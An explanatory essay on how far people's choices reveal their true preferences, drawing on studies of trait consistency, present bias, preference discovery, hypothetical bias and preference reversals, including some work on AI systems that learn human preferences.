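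This is a good argument that readers should infer something from an assigned essay, but it does not establish that Jones and Harris's readers inferred the right amount. Walker and colleagues chose not to fit their model to the sizes of the gaps, because these also depend on how widely opinions vary and on how readers use the scale. With the invented numbers above, the right adjustment was small, and a gap half as large as the one for freely chosen essays looks like a bigger adjustment than that. Nobody in these experiments had to discover the pressure on the writer, whereas the man on the train would have to find out that the woman slept three hours before he could allow for it.

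### From one occasion to many

Even when an observer allows perfectly for pressure, people still behave differently from one occasion to the next. *Personality and Assessment* (1968), by the psychologist Walter Mischel, reviewed research on traits such as honesty and punctuality and found that correlations between what people did in different situations seldom rose above about 0.3. A correlation of 1 would mean that the most punctual people in one situation are exactly as far ahead of the rest in the other, and a correlation of 0 would mean that punctuality in one doesn't help predict punctuality in the other. Some of Mischel's readers concluded that lasting traits hardly exist.

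Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists had been correlating single acts, which are poor measurements, just as one exam question is a poor measure of a student. He collected records of the same people over many days and found that one day's record predicted another's poorly, but averages over many days were stable.

The arithmetic behind his reply is a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown had published separately in 1910. If single observations correlate with each other at *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* of them is

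*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's average scores that comes from lasting differences between them. When single tests correlate at *r* = 0.2, the average of *k* = 10 tests has a reliability of 2/2.8, or about 0.71.

If people's behaviour on one day has a correlation of 0.2 with their behaviour on another, a fifth of the variation in a single day's behaviour reflects lasting differences between people, and the rest reflects the particular day. Averaging over ten days leaves the lasting part at 0.2, because it is the same every day, but shrinks the daily part from 0.8 to 0.08, because good and bad days partly cancel out. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.2 out of 0.28, or about 0.71. Reaching 0.9 would take 36 days.

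Mischel and Epstein can both be right, because they were asking about different things. Ten days of behaviour are a fairly good guide to a person's overall average but a much worse guide to the eleventh day. The ten-day average correlates with the eleventh day at only 0.38, and even perfect knowledge of the person's overall average would raise this no higher than 0.45. If the hours that people write on free days follow this pattern, a friend who has watched the woman on ten of them can say with some confidence whether she writes more than most people, but can't say much about next Sunday. The man, who has seen one day, can't say much about either.

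The formula assumes that whatever makes one day unusual is unrelated to the other days. Ten journeys in the same noisy carriage break that assumption, as do the two journeys after the same week. The average of those ten journeys could be a bad measure of how much she writes in general, even though it would be a good measure of how much she writes in noisy carriages.

### When the same question gets a different answer

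People's answers can vary even when the question stays the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and years of life to be gained. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, and six of those pairs came up twice. So that people would not recognise the repeats, the features appeared in a new order and the patients sometimes switched sides. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

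On average, the participants departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and did so more often on pairs with more trade-offs. A person's usual answer is the one she gives at least half the time, so even somebody who tossed a coin for each of six answers would depart from it only about 34 per cent of the time on average. At 20 per cent, the participants were more than halfway from perfect consistency to coin-tossing on the hardest pairs.

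For an easy pair, one answer is good evidence of what a person usually says. If she gives her usual answer 94 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.94/0.06, or about 16. At 80 per cent it falls to 4. These percentages are averages, and some participants' answers were much less stable than others'.

Keswani and colleagues are interested in AI systems that learn moral preferences from people's answers, usually collected on one occasion. Their models made more mistakes about unstable participants. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both changed than for people whose answers and rules both stayed the same. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices fit either explanation. The patients were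 imaginary and the participants were not doctors, so people might be more or less stable when making real decisions.

### When one test is enough

One observation can settle a question if the rival explanations make it very improbable. For the man's probability that the woman wants to write to fall from 0.7 to below 0.05 in a single day, he would need a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 44. Even if every woman without an interest in writing watched films, that would require no more than about one in 44 of those who want to write to do the same. Far more of them would watch films in a noisy carriage after a short night.

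How close a test comes to this depends on which way the situation pushes. Walker and colleagues discuss a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar. Her gift shows little generosity if a stern attendant is watching, and a lot if something discouraged her from giving. They write *s* for the push from the situation, *d* for the person's own disposition and *a* for the probability that she acts, and assume that

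log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*

Under the same formula, a lukewarm woman (*d* = 0) writes on half of her free days when nothing pushes her either way, and a keen one (*d* = 3) writes on 95 per cent of hers. The table gives the likelihood ratio for each result under three kinds of conditions.

| Conditions | If she writes, in favour of "keen" | If she does not, in favour of "lukewarm" |
|---|---|---|
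| Strongly against writing (*s* = −3) | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| Neutral (*s* = 0) | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| Strongly for writing (*s* = 3) | 1.05 | 19 |

The man learns most about her when she does the opposite of what the conditions encourage. A day of films would be strong evidence that she wasn't keen if she were rested, in a quiet carriage, with the manuscript open and the next scene planned. If she had slept three hours and still wrote all day next to a crying child, he could be fairly sure that she was keen. The journey he actually saw, with bad conditions and no writing, belongs in the cell with a ratio of 1.9, close to the ratio of 2 in his favour from the invented numbers at the start.

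All these ratios cover only the explanations the observer has thought of. Suppose he has checked the noise, her sleep and her plans, but hasn't thought of the lost draft. He estimates that a woman who wants to write would almost never watch films under such conditions. If there is a 5 per cent chance of some obstacle like the lost draft, which would keep her from writing however much she wanted to, then films are at least 5 per cent probable even if she wants to write. The ratio can't fall below 1 to 20, so no single day of films, however perfect the conditions look, can lower his probability that she wants to write from 0.7 to below about 0.1.

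## Choices shaped by mistaken beliefs, weak self-control and inexperience

The man across the aisle could not allow for the lost draft, because he had not thought of it. An observer who suspects a particular cause can look for evidence of it. He could offer the woman a bet to find out whether she believes the draft is gone. He would need to know what she chose before the journey to tell whether she gave in to films she had meant to resist. And if she has never written fiction, he may learn little from her past choices, because she doesn't yet know whether she would like writing it.

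### A bet against the run

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) imagine a gambler who has seen a fair coin land heads six times in a row and can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads wins her a dollar with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins it with probability 0.45. She bets on tails, even though heads gives her a 27.5 per cent chance of the dollar and tails only 22.5 per cent.

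She may enjoy betting on a change so much that she accepts worse odds for it. Or she may believe the gambler's fallacy, that tails is "due" after so many heads. Köszegi and Rabin decide between these explanations by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands. If so, and if she prefers a higher chance of winning, she would bet on tails only if she thought tails more likely. A fair coin is no more likely to land tails after six heads, so the observer can infer that she is mistaken without asking her.

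The observer can also measure her belief by varying the odds until she changes sides. If she is indifferent at the odds above, she thinks tails has a probability of 0.55. In Köszegi and Rabin's example, the gambler puts the probability of tails at 0.55 after six heads, 0.45 after six tails and 0.5 when she has seen no flips.

An economist who rejects the assumption can still explain all of this. The gambler might like betting on tails after a run of heads and on heads after a run of tails, and have no favourite otherwise, which is consistent with her bets. Köszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky", but their better argument is that an economist who allows for them can no longer learn what else she likes. Suppose that after six heads she arranges to receive blueberries if the coin lands tails and huckleberries if it lands heads, and that after six tails she arranges the opposite. If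 she believes a change is due, she has attached blueberries to the result she expects, so she likes blueberries more. But if her tastes depend on the coin, her choice doesn't show which berries she prefers.

The assumption is not always this safe. Someone with savings in the stock market will be poorer if it falls, so a dollar will be worth more to her then. She might therefore bet on a fall even if she expects a rise.

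On the train, the man could let the woman choose between winning five pounds if her draft is on the laptop and winning five pounds if a coin lands heads. If she chooses the coin, she probably thinks the draft is gone. That would remove much of the evidence he thought he had, but it would not show that she wants to write. To find that out, he would have to tell her about the folder and see whether she opens it.

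### Writing next week, but not today

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the usual model, a person adds up the costs and benefits of an action, but first multiplies everything that comes later by a number *β* (beta) between 0 and 1:

value = what happens now + *β* × (everything that happens later)

Suppose the effort of a day's writing is worth −6 to the woman, having the chapter later is worth 10, and her *β* is 0.5. On the train, writing is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 to her, so she watches films. A week earlier, the effort and the chapter were both in the future, so writing was worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = +2 to her, and she would have chosen to write if someone had asked her then.

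A second woman has no present bias but cares less about the novel, so a chapter is worth only 5 to her.

| | Value of writing, a week before | Value of writing, on the train |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased, chapter worth 10 | +2 | −1 |
| Not biased, chapter worth 5 | −1 | −1 |

The two women behave the same way on the train, apparently for the same reason, since writing is worth −1 to each. An observer can tell them apart only by a choice made in advance.

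The present-biased woman can also put off writing indefinitely. Each morning, she values writing that day at −1 and writing the next day at +2, so she plans to start tomorrow, much as Akerlof planned to post his box.

How a person responds to this depends on whether she foresees it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym where joining has a payoff of −1, exercising one step later has a payoff of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a payoff of 30. Their agent divides payoffs one step away by 2 and payoffs two steps away by 3, a form of hyperbolic discounting, which also favours the present. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

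An agent that sticks to its original plan joins a gym and exercises. A naive agent, which does not foresee that it will change its mind, joins but then goes home without exercising. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and never joins, because it would pay for a membership it wouldn't use. All three have the same rewards, but someone who watched only the sophisticated agent would conclude that it had no interest in exercise.

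### Restricting one's own options

A sophisticated person can also make the later choice harder to get wrong by using what economists call a commitment device. The woman could delete the films before she leaves, or promise a friend a forfeit if she doesn't write. With the numbers above, a forfeit of 2, due the same day, would be enough, because not writing would leave her 2 worse off and writing only 1. If the man had seen her delete the films the night before, he would have had good evidence both that she wanted to write and that she distrusted herself, because a woman who only wanted to watch films would have had no reason to delete them.

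*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applies this reasoning to someone choosing where to eat. The person goes to a doughnut shop twice, and on a third trip takes a long way round to a vegetarian café, avoiding the doughnuts. Under a model that leaves out temptation, the person appears to prefer doughnuts and the third trip is treated as random error. The paper's model allows for temptation and gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent agreed. Both figures are only a little above one half, so the detour barely outweighs the two visits to the doughnut shop, but simply counting the visits would give the opposite answer.

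Not using a commitment device shows much less than using one. A naive woman sees no need for one because she expects to write anyway. A sophisticated woman may want to keep her options open in case she sleeps badly or her sister joins her. In *Choice reversal without temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) followed people's plans over several dates and found widespread demand for flexibility.

Köszegi and Rabin suggest testing whether a person overestimates her self-control by letting her bet on her own behaviour. She attaches a small sum of money to either exercising or watching television, and receives it only if she later chooses that option. Suppose she always bets on exercise but always watches television, and that she picks exercise when she can limit herself in advance to one of the two. We can then infer that she wants her later self to exercise and wrongly believes that she will.

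The bet has to be too small to change what she does, or she could use it as a commitment device. Even a small bet can fail to reveal her beliefs if her behaviour varies. Someone who exercises a quarter of the time might bet that she will exercise to encourage herself, knowing that she will probably lose. Köszegi and Rabin say they have not found a way to measure beliefs in such cases.

### Plans that people revise

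Many researchers have tested for present bias by asking people to choose in advance and then letting them change their minds. In a well-known 1998 study, Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack to eat a week later. About half chose a healthy one. When the day came and the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, only about 20 per cent chose a healthy one. This looks like a clear case of people planning to eat healthily and then giving in to temptation.

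*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that people without present bias could have produced the same figures. Suppose that on the day, each person has an 80 per cent chance of slightly preferring the unhealthy snack, by 1 unit of utility, and a 20 per cent chance of having overeaten and strongly preferring the healthy one, by 5. Someone who has to choose in advance without knowing which they will prefer should take the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38 per cent of people do not know and the rest do, then 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50 per cent, choose the healthy snack in advance. On the day, 20 per cent choose it. About 30 per cent of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, although everyone is choosing sensibly with the information they have.

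Strack and Taubinsky call people time-consistent if they have correct expectations and their advance choices maximise their later utility on average. They then prove that when there are two options, and an observer sees only how people rank them, the choices rule out time consistency only if people who prefer one option in advance *always* prefer the other later. The same holds for more than two options arranged along a line, such as hours of work, if each person later has one favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of this type that found such a complete reversal.

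The woman could therefore plan to write every Sunday, write on only one Sunday in twenty, and still be time-consistent. Writing might be worth −1 on nineteen Sundays and +20 on the one when she has an idea. The average is +0.05, so she would be right to choose writing if she had to make one choice in advance for all twenty.

The theorem is about what the choices rule out, not what they make likely. If she wrote on only one Sunday in a hundred, that Sunday would have to be worth more than 99 times what she loses on an ordinary one. An observer who finds this hard to believe can reasonably suspect present bias, but his suspicion depends on how much he thinks good Sundays are worth.

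Estimates of *β* depend on such views too. Strack and Taubinsky consider workers who plan to divide a task equally between two dates, but on the first date do only 45 per cent of it on average. Under different assumptions about the task and what the workers learn in between, the same data give values of *β* from 0.15, an extreme present bias, to 8.17, which would mean the workers care far more about the later date than the present. Adding data on who accepts a commitment device does not generally settle the value either.

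Unlike rankings, the prices a person asks can reveal time inconsistency. Suppose a friend offers to pay the woman next year for a day of dull editing. She regards the effort as equivalent to losing 6, and she values the money at face value. Asked in advance, she weights the effort and the money by the same 0.5, so she wants at least 6. On the day, the effort counts in full but the money still counts for half, so she wants at least 12. Dividing 6 by 12 gives her *β*. Her price will be higher on days when she is tired, but if she were time-consistent, the average over many days would equal the price she named in advance. This method works only if next year's money is worth the same to her whatever she learns in the meantime, which is plausible for small sums.

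Some evidence suggests that changing circumstances matter a great deal in these studies. Strack and Taubinsky cite a food-choice experiment that measured people's tendency to switch to unhealthier food on two occasions. The correlation between the two was between 0.2 and 0.33, so a person's behaviour on one occasion poorly predicted their behaviour on the other. Switching should have been more stable if it mainly reflected each person's fixed degree of present bias.

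Even when a reversal clearly involves a mistake, it may not be clear which choice was mistaken. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who expects to give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose this now if she could. During labour she asks for the anaesthetic. If she has a self-control problem, her earlier choice reflects what she wants. But she may instead have shown projection bias, underestimating how much her preferences would change when her condition did. In that case she did not appreciate how bad the pain would be, and her later choice is the better guide to what she wants.

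The would-be novelist may likewise have planned to write while she was comfortable at home and had forgotten how unpleasant writing is. To check, an observer could ask her on both tired and rested evenings to bet on what she will do next Sunday. If her bets change with how she feels that evening, but her behaviour depends only on how she feels on Sunday, she is projecting her current feelings onto the future. Köszegi and Rabin make this point with the example of hunger, and note that a self-control problem would not explain this pattern.

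### Never having tried

Someone who has never written fiction may not know whether she would enjoy it. The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover their preferences through experience, a view known as the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, a person can have a lasting taste for something and still not choose it, because she has never found out that she likes it.

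Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, studied what happens when trying new things is costly. In their online experiment, 646 people spent a small budget on bread and ten imaginary fruits in each of 10 or 20 rounds. A unit of bread was always worth 65 points, and 1,000 points were worth a dollar. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, which differed from person to person. Participants did not know these values but saw a starting guess for each fruit, which the researchers made by adding a random error of up to 25 or 49 points in either direction to its true value. Once a participant bought a unit of a fruit, the software showed its true value from then on. Bread was available in every round, but each fruit appeared in only a quarter or half of them.

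Participants often contradicted their earlier choices, buying more of one fruit than another in one round and doing the opposite later. The first five rounds gave them time to build up a record of choices, and after that these reversals became less common as the experiment went on. Learning explains only some of the reversals. In 21 per cent of all choices, participants took something they had already tried even though a better option was available and they knew its value too.

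Most people stopped exploring before they had tried everything. Only 16 per cent of those with 10 rounds tried every fruit, compared with 50 per cent of those with 20. In the 20-round version, three quarters bought nothing new in the last five rounds. An observer who saw only those rounds might have thought these people knew what they liked.

At the start, participants' guesses were about right on average. By the end of 20 rounds, their guesses about fruits they had still not tried were about 15 points too low. Suppose two fruits are both worth 70. If a participant guesses 90 for the first, she buys it, learns its true value, and still prefers it to bread. If she guesses 50 for the second, she buys bread instead and never finds out that she is giving up 5 points a unit. Because people act on guesses that are too high and so correct them, the errors that remain are mostly guesses that are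 too low.

The losses were small in this experiment. In the last of the 20 rounds, participants earned 95 per cent of what they could have earned with full knowledge, and some of the shortfall came from ordinary errors. But participants could easily try a unit of imaginary fruit and learn its value at once. Delaney and colleagues expect worse problems with large, indivisible choices such as houses, jobs and partners. Writing a novel may be similar, because someone might have to write for months before she knew whether she liked it. The researchers also assumed what Plott proposed, by giving each fruit a fixed value for participants to discover. The results show how people behave if tastes work like this, but many psychologists doubt that people have such stable tastes.

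Consistency tests would not detect this problem, because someone who always buys bread passes them. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) concludes that people's choices eventually become stable but may not match their true preferences.

Two kinds of further evidence would help. The first is whether the woman gives something up to keep learning what she likes. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) shows that choices between combinations of something to consume now and a set of options for later can reveal what a person still expects to learn. If she would take a dull-looking writing class this month only if she could sign up for more next month, that would suggest she is taking it to find out whether she likes writing. The second is what she does after trying writing. If someone paid her to write every morning for a month and she carried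 on after the payments stopped, her earlier lack of interest would have been a poor guide to what she would enjoy. It would still be unclear whether the month had uncovered a taste for writing or created one.

### Whether "mistake" is the observer's opinion

Many economists distrust all such explanations. When an observer says that the woman's films were a mistake, he may just be replacing her idea of a good day with his own. If he can call any choice he dislikes a mistake, he can attribute any preference to her.

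Köszegi and Rabin reply that they infer a person's goals from her own behaviour and usually do not rule out any goal in advance. If the gambler had attached huckleberries to the result she thought was due, they would have concluded that she preferred huckleberries. Their theory of her mistake also has to fit her other bets, so they cannot adjust it to reach a particular conclusion about what she prefers.

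Köszegi and Rabin add that an observer who takes every choice at face value also makes untestable assumptions. Someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might, in principle, be happiest if others imposed the death on her without giving her a choice. Her choices could never refute this, because the idea concerns what happens when she has none. Everyone rejects the idea because of what they assume about people. In a note, Köszegi and Rabin concede that their own assumptions may contain value judgements, and say that the standard approach is equally open to this complaint.

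This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that choices reveal welfare without assumptions. It works best for the gambler, because hardly anyone would defend her view of the coin once they understood it. It is less convincing for present bias. Writing was worth +2 to the woman a week before the journey and −1 on the day, and both valuations were hers. An observer who calls the *β* of 0.5 an error favours her earlier valuation over her later one, and nothing in the model justifies that choice. Watching her for longer may not help, since Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data on such an agent's behaviour in a given environment generally leave open what it would do if it weighted the future differently. He could ask her which valuation she stands by, but then he would be relying on what she says as well as what she does.

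## When what people say and what they do disagree

The woman on the train has told people that she wants to write a novel, but she spent a free day watching films. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, describes a similar conflict in someone who talks at length about composers and concertos but whose music app has logged 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. Many economists and psychologists would trust the listening record, because people give up nothing by talking. Stafford partly agrees, but he doubts that either source gives a simple or transparent measure of what a person wants.

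### How far people overstate

Hypothetical bias is the tendency to answer differently when nothing depends on the answer, usually by overstating what one would do. Researchers measure it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what people pay when the money is real. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 28 studies with 83 such comparisons. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, so a typical stated payment was £13.50 for every £10 actually paid. A minority of comparisons had much higher ratios, which may be why many economists believed that people overstate by a factor of two or three.

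Nobody has shown that this ratio applies to hours of writing. If it did, a woman who expected to write for ten hours would write for about seven and a half, so exaggeration of the usual size is a poor explanation for a day with no writing. People who call the gap a "bias" also assume that the real payment is the correct answer, but someone may pay less than a thing is worth to her because she is short of money that week.

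People may also say they want something because it makes them look good. Špecián (2019), in *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences*, suspects that many people who claim to want an industrious, healthy and moral life, but often fail to act on it, are mainly trying to look good. They may not realise they are doing this. The same may be true of someone who says she wants to write a novel. An anonymous questionnaire would remove the audience, but she would still give the same answer if she had convinced herself it was true.

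Even an honest person may not have a settled answer. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans to compare whole lives. Each participant read six pairs of life stories, most of them three to five paragraphs long, covering work, family, friends, income and death, and was asked of each pair, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The researchers used 28 basic stories and randomly varied some details, including age at death (from 60 to 90) and household income (up to a third above or below a typical figure for the job). This let the researchers estimate how much income people would give up for a longer life. Wages are a poor guide to that trade-off because dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many ways besides risk and pay.

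The results cover 2,907 people, of whom 2,051 also completed a second survey. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers model people as answering at random 30 per cent of the time. Both of a person's answers are then genuine 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and half of the remaining 51 per cent match by luck, which gives about 74 per cent. Two different people agreed on 61 per cent of pairs. With the randomness removed, the model implies that on average 80 per cent of people prefer the same life in a pair.

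Abdel Haq and colleagues then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. Its choices predicted a person's choices better than another person's choices did, partly because its answers were less random. They estimate that it picked the life most people prefer in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs. When it answered without reasoning first, its trade-off rates between income and longevity, and between income and hardship at work, were within 50 per cent of people's. The survey results were not yet public, so the model could not have copied them.

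This is good evidence that people's writing reveals much about which lives they find attractive. It is weaker evidence about what they would choose, because nobody received either life and the model was matching stated preferences. The researchers acknowledge that the model may be reproducing people's biases. Giving it a participant's age, family situation and attitudes did not meaningfully improve the match. The method is therefore better suited to learning what a typical American would say than what this woman wants.

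### Choices that leave everyone worse off

People can only choose from the options they have. Stafford retells an anecdote in which an economist and a friend pass a sports car dealership. The friend says he would like one of the cars. The economist replies that the friend doesn't want one, because if he did, he would have bought it. The friend meant that he would buy one if he had the money.

Stafford takes a more extreme example from Tom Slee's 2006 book *No One Makes You Shop at Wal-Mart*. A walker falls down a deep well in remote country, and his companion offers to throw him a rope for a million dollars. If the walker pays, he shows that he prefers losing a million dollars to dying. He would still rather have had the rope for nothing, so his paying doesn't show that he likes the deal.

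Choices can mislead in this way even when nobody behaves badly. Slee adapts a model that the economist George Akerlof published in 1970. Suppose a reliable used car is worth $14,000 to buyers and an unreliable one $10,000, and that owners will not accept less than these amounts. Buyers cannot tell the cars apart. If half of the cars are reliable, a buyer might offer $12,000, but no owner of a reliable car would accept. The buyer realises that anyone willing to sell at that price must have an unreliable car, so she offers $10,000 and gets an unreliable car. An observer who saw only her purchase might think she did not care about reliability, though she would have paid $4,000 more for a reliable car.

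Social pressure can also change what people choose. Edelman mentions purchases people make to keep up with their neighbours or signal loyalty to their group. He also mentions products that have become necessary for things people used to do without them, such as a social media account for finding a job. If all the woman's friends plan to discuss a series of films at the weekend, she may watch it on the train to avoid being left out, and each friend may be watching for the same reason.

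In a coordination trap, each person makes the best choice available to them, but together their choices leave everyone worse off. Slee's title refers to small shops that close because their customers go to Wal-Mart. In an invented example, a town has 1,000 households, and each values having shops in the centre at £200 a year. A household saves £50 a year by switching to a large store outside town. The central shops will close if most households switch, but one household's spending makes almost no difference. Each household is therefore better off switching, whatever the others do. They all switch, the shops close, and each household is £150 a year worse off.

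The residents' choices don't show that they preferred a town without shops, because no household ever had a choice between a town with shops and one without. Each could either save £50 or give up that saving and have a negligible effect on whether the shops survived. A vote on a levy of £100 a year to keep the shops open would have been a better test. It would also have guarded against hypothetical bias, since residents may exaggerate when they say they love small shops.

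Stafford cites a hostile review of Slee's book by the economist Alex Tabarrok. As Stafford understands it, Tabarrok complains that Slee leaves out much of what economists know about markets, including ways to avoid such problems. For example, the owner of a reliable car could offer a warranty, which would be expensive for someone selling an unreliable car. This is a fair objection to Slee's view of markets, but an observer who wants to infer preferences from purchases still has to find out whether the buyer could have had a warranty.

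### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

An observer might hope to avoid these problems by giving people simple options in a laboratory and paying them according to their answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that two such tests of the same preference can disagree. They used pairs of bets like these:

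| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | +$3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | +$3.94 |

Participants first chose whether they would rather play the safe bet or the long shot in each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should price it higher, but many people who chose it put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists and economists call this a preference reversal.

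In the first experiment, 173 students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of them set a higher price on the other one. In the second experiment, other students named the highest price they would pay for each bet.

The third experiment used real payments and only 14 students. Each went through the choices and the prices three times, and only the last answers counted. To encourage honest prices, the researchers used a roulette wheel to generate an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise played it. A student gains nothing by exaggerating under this rule. If a bet is worth $4 to him but he prices it at $7, he misses the chance to sell it when the offer is $5.

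The proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report imply the following rates of reversal.

| Experiment | Reversals after choosing the safe bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Many economists suspected a flaw in the method. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed thirteen possible explanations, including confusion, weak incentives and the possibility that participants might have suspected a trick because the earlier experimenters were psychologists. They designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. People who had chosen the safe bet reversed about 56 per cent of the time without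 incentives and about 70 per cent of the time with real money at stake.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*), so the effect is not limited to students who rarely gamble.

Carelessness and indifference do not explain the pattern well. In the first experiment, students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, on a scale from 1 to 4. Those who chose the safe bet gave average ratings of 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested a model in which each person has one true ranking but sometimes reports it wrongly. Let *p* be the probability that someone truly prefers the safe bet. In every experiment, the results could fit the model only if *p*(1 − *p*) were greater than 0.25, which is impossible because its maximum, at *p* = 0.5,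 is 0.25.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price bets and choose between them using different methods. When pricing an attractive bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. The long shot needs a much larger adjustment than the safe bet, and people do not adjust it enough. In the first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while prices for the safe bets averaged 7 cents below it. When people choose between two bets, there is no obvious starting point, and they can compare the odds directly. The second experiment supports this account. Across 49 pairs of bets, a bigger prize on the long shot went with higher prices for it, but had almost no relation to which bet people chose. Differences in the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

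Another possibility is that people's preferences really are circular. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, separated these explanations by adding a sum of cash. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. They would also ask her to choose between each bet and $5 in cash. If she takes the $5 over the long shot, she priced the long shot too high. If she takes the long shot over the $5, and the $5 over the safe bet, her choices are circular. About two thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone, and only about a tenth were circular. This suggests an observer should usually trust the choice more than the price, at least for bets of this kind.

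Randomness may still play some part. Collins and James (2015) explain the reversals by combining randomness with the effect of the task, and they note that Cox and Grether (1996) reduced how often reversals occurred in their experiments.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students from the third experiment, explained the inconsistency and pressed them to resolve it. Six soon changed an answer. Three more did so only after the interviewer showed how he could exploit them. He could sell a student the long shot for $7, exchange it for the safe bet that the student preferred, and buy that back for $4. The student would then be $3 poorer and own neither bet, and the interviewer could start again. The last two refused to change anything and insisted that all their answers reflected their true feelings.

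The would-be novelist faces something like these two bets. A day of films is almost certain to be fairly pleasant, while a novel might bring great satisfaction but could easily bring none. When someone asks how much a finished novel would mean to her, she may start from the satisfaction it could bring and adjust too little for the odds, but she may give the odds more weight when she has to choose between watching a film and writing. None of these experiments tested novelists, but if she judges as the students did, she could be sincere when she talks about the novel and still choose the films.

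### Taking choices as the final word

If statements and choices can both mislead, it is unclear what makes a preference someone's real one. One answer is that only choices count. Špecián illustrates this view with a story told by the economist Richard Thaler, whose dinner guests ate half a bowl of cashews in five minutes. Thaler hid the bowl so that they would still be hungry for dinner, and everyone was pleased. On this view, he cannot have made them better off by removing what they were choosing. If they had said they wanted to stop but kept eating, they would only have shown that they preferred eating cashews while complaining to eating them while chatting about the weather.

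On this view, the woman on the train preferred films and likes telling people about a novel. Its advantage is that no stranger can overrule her by claiming to know her better than she does. But it does not support the stranger's verdict, because her choice on a train doesn't show how she ranks writing against other things elsewhere. Preference reversals are a bigger problem for the view. If a student chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, with real money at stake both times, an observer who treats both acts as authoritative has to attribute contradictory rankings to him.

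Philosophers disagree about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices. Daniel Hausman, in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls revealed preference theory completely untenable. He thinks a preference is a person's own comparison of two alternatives, all things considered. On this view, a woman can prefer working on her draft to watching films, yet watch films because she thinks the draft is lost. Kate Vredenburgh, in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, defends the behavioural approach. She assumes that one thing explains another if the second would have been different had the first been different. On that assumption, a pattern in someone's choices can help explain what they do without any claim about their mind.

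People sometimes go further and argue that anyone who pursues a goal inefficiently does not care much about it. For example, employers say they want clever staff and use school records to find them. An intelligence test would be cheap, so by this argument employers who do not use one cannot really want clever staff. Similarly, people who say they care about the distant future must not care much, because they rarely set money aside for it, although the money could grow for centuries. A friend of the woman might argue the same way, pointing out that she goes to talks by novelists and buys handsome notebooks but never writes the 300 words before breakfast that would finish the book.

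The argument assumes that people look for the most efficient way to get what they want, but often they do not. They may never have heard of the more efficient method, or may not believe that it works. Someone who cares about the distant future could reasonably doubt that her savings would last three hundred years without being confiscated or misused. An employer may want clever staff and still find it awkward to give applicants a test that no other firm uses.

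Defenders of the argument reply that an employer who won't put up with a little awkwardness wants to avoid it more than he wants clever staff. This is a reasonable inference, but it shows only that he cares less about clever staff than he claims. It also fails when he doesn't use a method because he has never heard of it, since he can't have weighed it up.

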